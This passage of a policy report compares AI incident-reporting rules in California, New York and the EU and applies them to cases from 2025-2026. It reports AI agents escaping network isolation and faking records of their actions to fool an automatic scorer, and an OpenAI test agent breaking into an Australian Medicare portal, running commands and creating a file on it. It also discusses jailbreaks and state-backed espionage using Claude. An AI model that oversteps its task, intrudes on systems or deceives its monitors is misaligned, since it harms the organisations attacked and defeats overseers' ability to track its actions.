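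In June, when the Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. SB 53 would not normally require it to report either. This promise comes closer to a reporting rule, but it applies only to Anthropic.

After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" (Fortune, 2026). A federal rule could replace much of the states' work, because California and New York both let developers comply by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal standard.

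### How the four main cases would have fared

The following table applies the definitions to four cases. It ignores the laws' effective dates because none of the American laws was in force in 2025. It uses California's definition for all three states.

| Case | California's definition | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | **No.** Nobody has reported that they reached the weights or that anyone was hurt. | **Doubtful, probably no.** Using a model is not copying its weights. Misuse of a vendor's access might be a cybersecurity breach, but the known results were not serious. |
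| Amazon's researchers jailbreak Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | **No.** They tested known and planted flaws, and nobody was harmed. | **No.** The test did not lead to a breach. |
| GTG-1002 uses Claude for espionage, September 2025 | **Probably no.** No injury or damage near $1 billion is known, and people approved the main steps. | **Probably yes, within five days.** Claude took part in cyberattacks, and a handful succeeded. |
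| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | **Doubtful, and the state says no.** Nobody was injured, but the agents may have met the deception clause. | **Probably yes, within five days.** It was a cyberattack by the developer's own models, though most ran on one that OpenAI never released. |

The clause on deceptive models is hard to apply to the Hugging Face case. The agents bypassed OpenAI's network isolation and learned to fake records of their actions. SB 53 excuses deception in a test designed to bring it out, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. On the other hand, the deception was aimed mainly at an automatic scorer, and the fake records investigators found were small trials. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the scorer was part of OpenAI's "monitoring" and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI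 thinks it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered any of the three state laws.

How the EU rules apply is also uncertain. The code covers a model's whole life, including development, so an incident during testing should count. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a five-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on 25 July. For GTG-1002, Anthropic spent ten days in September 2025 working out the extent of the campaign, and would have had to send a first report before it had finished. It said at the time that it had shared information with the authorities, but did not name them. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders might not know whether either company had filed one.

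### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's handling of a break-in shows how slow a developer can be without a deadline. In June 2026 one of its agents got into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed.

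In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal. It found that the portal's public reporting page would run anyone's commands without a password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent also saw non-public statistics, but that the portal held no personal health or financial data. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

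OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after learning of it. Counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the EU code's five-day deadline on 17 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August.

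These limits probably would not have applied. The break-in hurt nobody, so it falls outside the state definitions unless the deception clause covers it, and it is doubtful that an intrusion this small would count as serious under the EU code. Any report under these rules would have gone to an American state or the AI Office, not to Australia. None of the rules requires a developer to warn the organisation its model attacked.

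The government was slow too. OpenAI emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and staff opened the message about 36 hours later. They began checking it after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had been too slow and that investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

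In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to understand more of the facts. He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that the company had by then told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to search for more.

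A company has to spend that money before most reporting deadlines start. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when the developer has grounds to believe one has occurred. OpenAI searched its old records and had to disclose what it found. A rival that never searched would have nothing to report, and not searching would not break either law's deadline.

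### Warnings from outside

Researchers who find a jailbreak usually have to rely on the developer to respond. In July 2026 Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, warned the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of jailbreaks, and Moonshot later opened a review. The American and European reporting rules set no deadline for such a response, because a jailbreak that nobody has used to do harm is not an incident under any of them. Moonshot also publishes its models' weights, so even a quick fix would not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

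Bug-report programmes make this exchange more orderly. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the two agree on when to publish. Some companies pay for good reports. The arrangement suits ordinary software, where users can install a fix. It works less well for jailbreaks, since a developer may block one wording of a prompt while the technique still works in another. The company also decides what counts, as Anthropic does with the reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks it receives through HackerOne.

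Outsiders can report to the government instead, with limited effect. All three state laws let members of the public report a critical safety incident. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would have no incident to report. The EU code asks signatories to tell users and other outsiders how to report serious incidents to the company or the authorities, which may help once harm has occurred.

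Public databases fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects cases largely from news coverage, so it is useful for finding incidents that are already public. Under the EU code, developers should search such databases, along with police reports, research papers and social media, for incidents involving their models. A news-based database could include the Mythos Preview access because somebody talked to Bloomberg, but it could not have included the Medicare breach while only OpenAI knew about it, which was the case until September.

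### Inquiries after the event

Governments can also investigate after an incident becomes public. In the United States, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The European Commission can use the AI Act to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and can fine them for refusing or for giving misleading answers. These requests don't depend on how a developer classifies an incident, so they could cover cases that the reporting definitions miss, but only if officials know enough to make them.

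California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state sued under general laws over an incident that its AI reporting law had not covered. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.

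Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone is enforcing SB 53. In February a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Australia's inquiries have produced the most detailed public record of how a developer notified a victim. The government set up a taskforce to examine the Medicare breach and whether anyone had committed a crime, and a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The emails became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. Under the American laws, the public would have received at most an entry in an anonymised summary.

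### The case for wider duties and its costs

Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and the Institute for Law & AI argues that compulsory reports of serious events help close that gap. It also thinks evidence from real incidents can settle political disputes that theory can't. The case for compulsory reports is strongest for events that only the developer can see. Hugging Face noticed its own attackers, and a source told Bloomberg about the access to Mythos Preview, but Medicare's operator had noticed nothing.

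In August, OpenAI asked California for a stronger AI law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says the July escapes had not triggered the existing one. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI has already had to disclose this kind of incident. The proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare breach, and it would also address companies that don't monitor their models. But it doesn't say who should receive a report, and it would not cover stolen weights or GTG-1002, whose operators used a model already on sale.

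Wider reporting duties would have drawbacks. A report may describe a working jailbreak, so a government office that stores many such reports would attract spies. If developers had to report every successful jailbreak, officials would receive more reports than they could review. Gray Swan's public competition in November alone produced about 160,000 successful jailbreaks in under two weeks. A duty to report jailbreaks would therefore need a severity threshold.

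Disclosure can also expose a company to lawsuits. OpenAI voluntarily revealed the Hugging Face attack, and California sued it less than four months later. The suit may be justified, but another company's lawyers could conclude that it is safer to say less. To reduce this fear, the EU code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", although that wouldn't stop a prosecutor from using the facts in it. Mandatory reporting would at least prevent secretive companies from gaining an advantage over open ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a reporting requirement, and Anthropic said it would already notify the authorities within days.

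Theft of model weights and break-ins by a developer's own models seem worth reporting even if nobody has been hurt. These incidents are probably rare enough for officials to read every report, and waiting until someone is hurt defeats the purpose of a warning. The first notice could be brief and confidential, and the developer could explain the cause later. This is roughly how the EU code works.

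A duty to warn the victim would be even less of a burden, because it needs no new office and reveals nothing to the public. Services Australia's staff tested the Medicare portal on 15 September and found that the flaw was still there, almost three months after the agent had found it. Any other attacker could have used it in the meantime.
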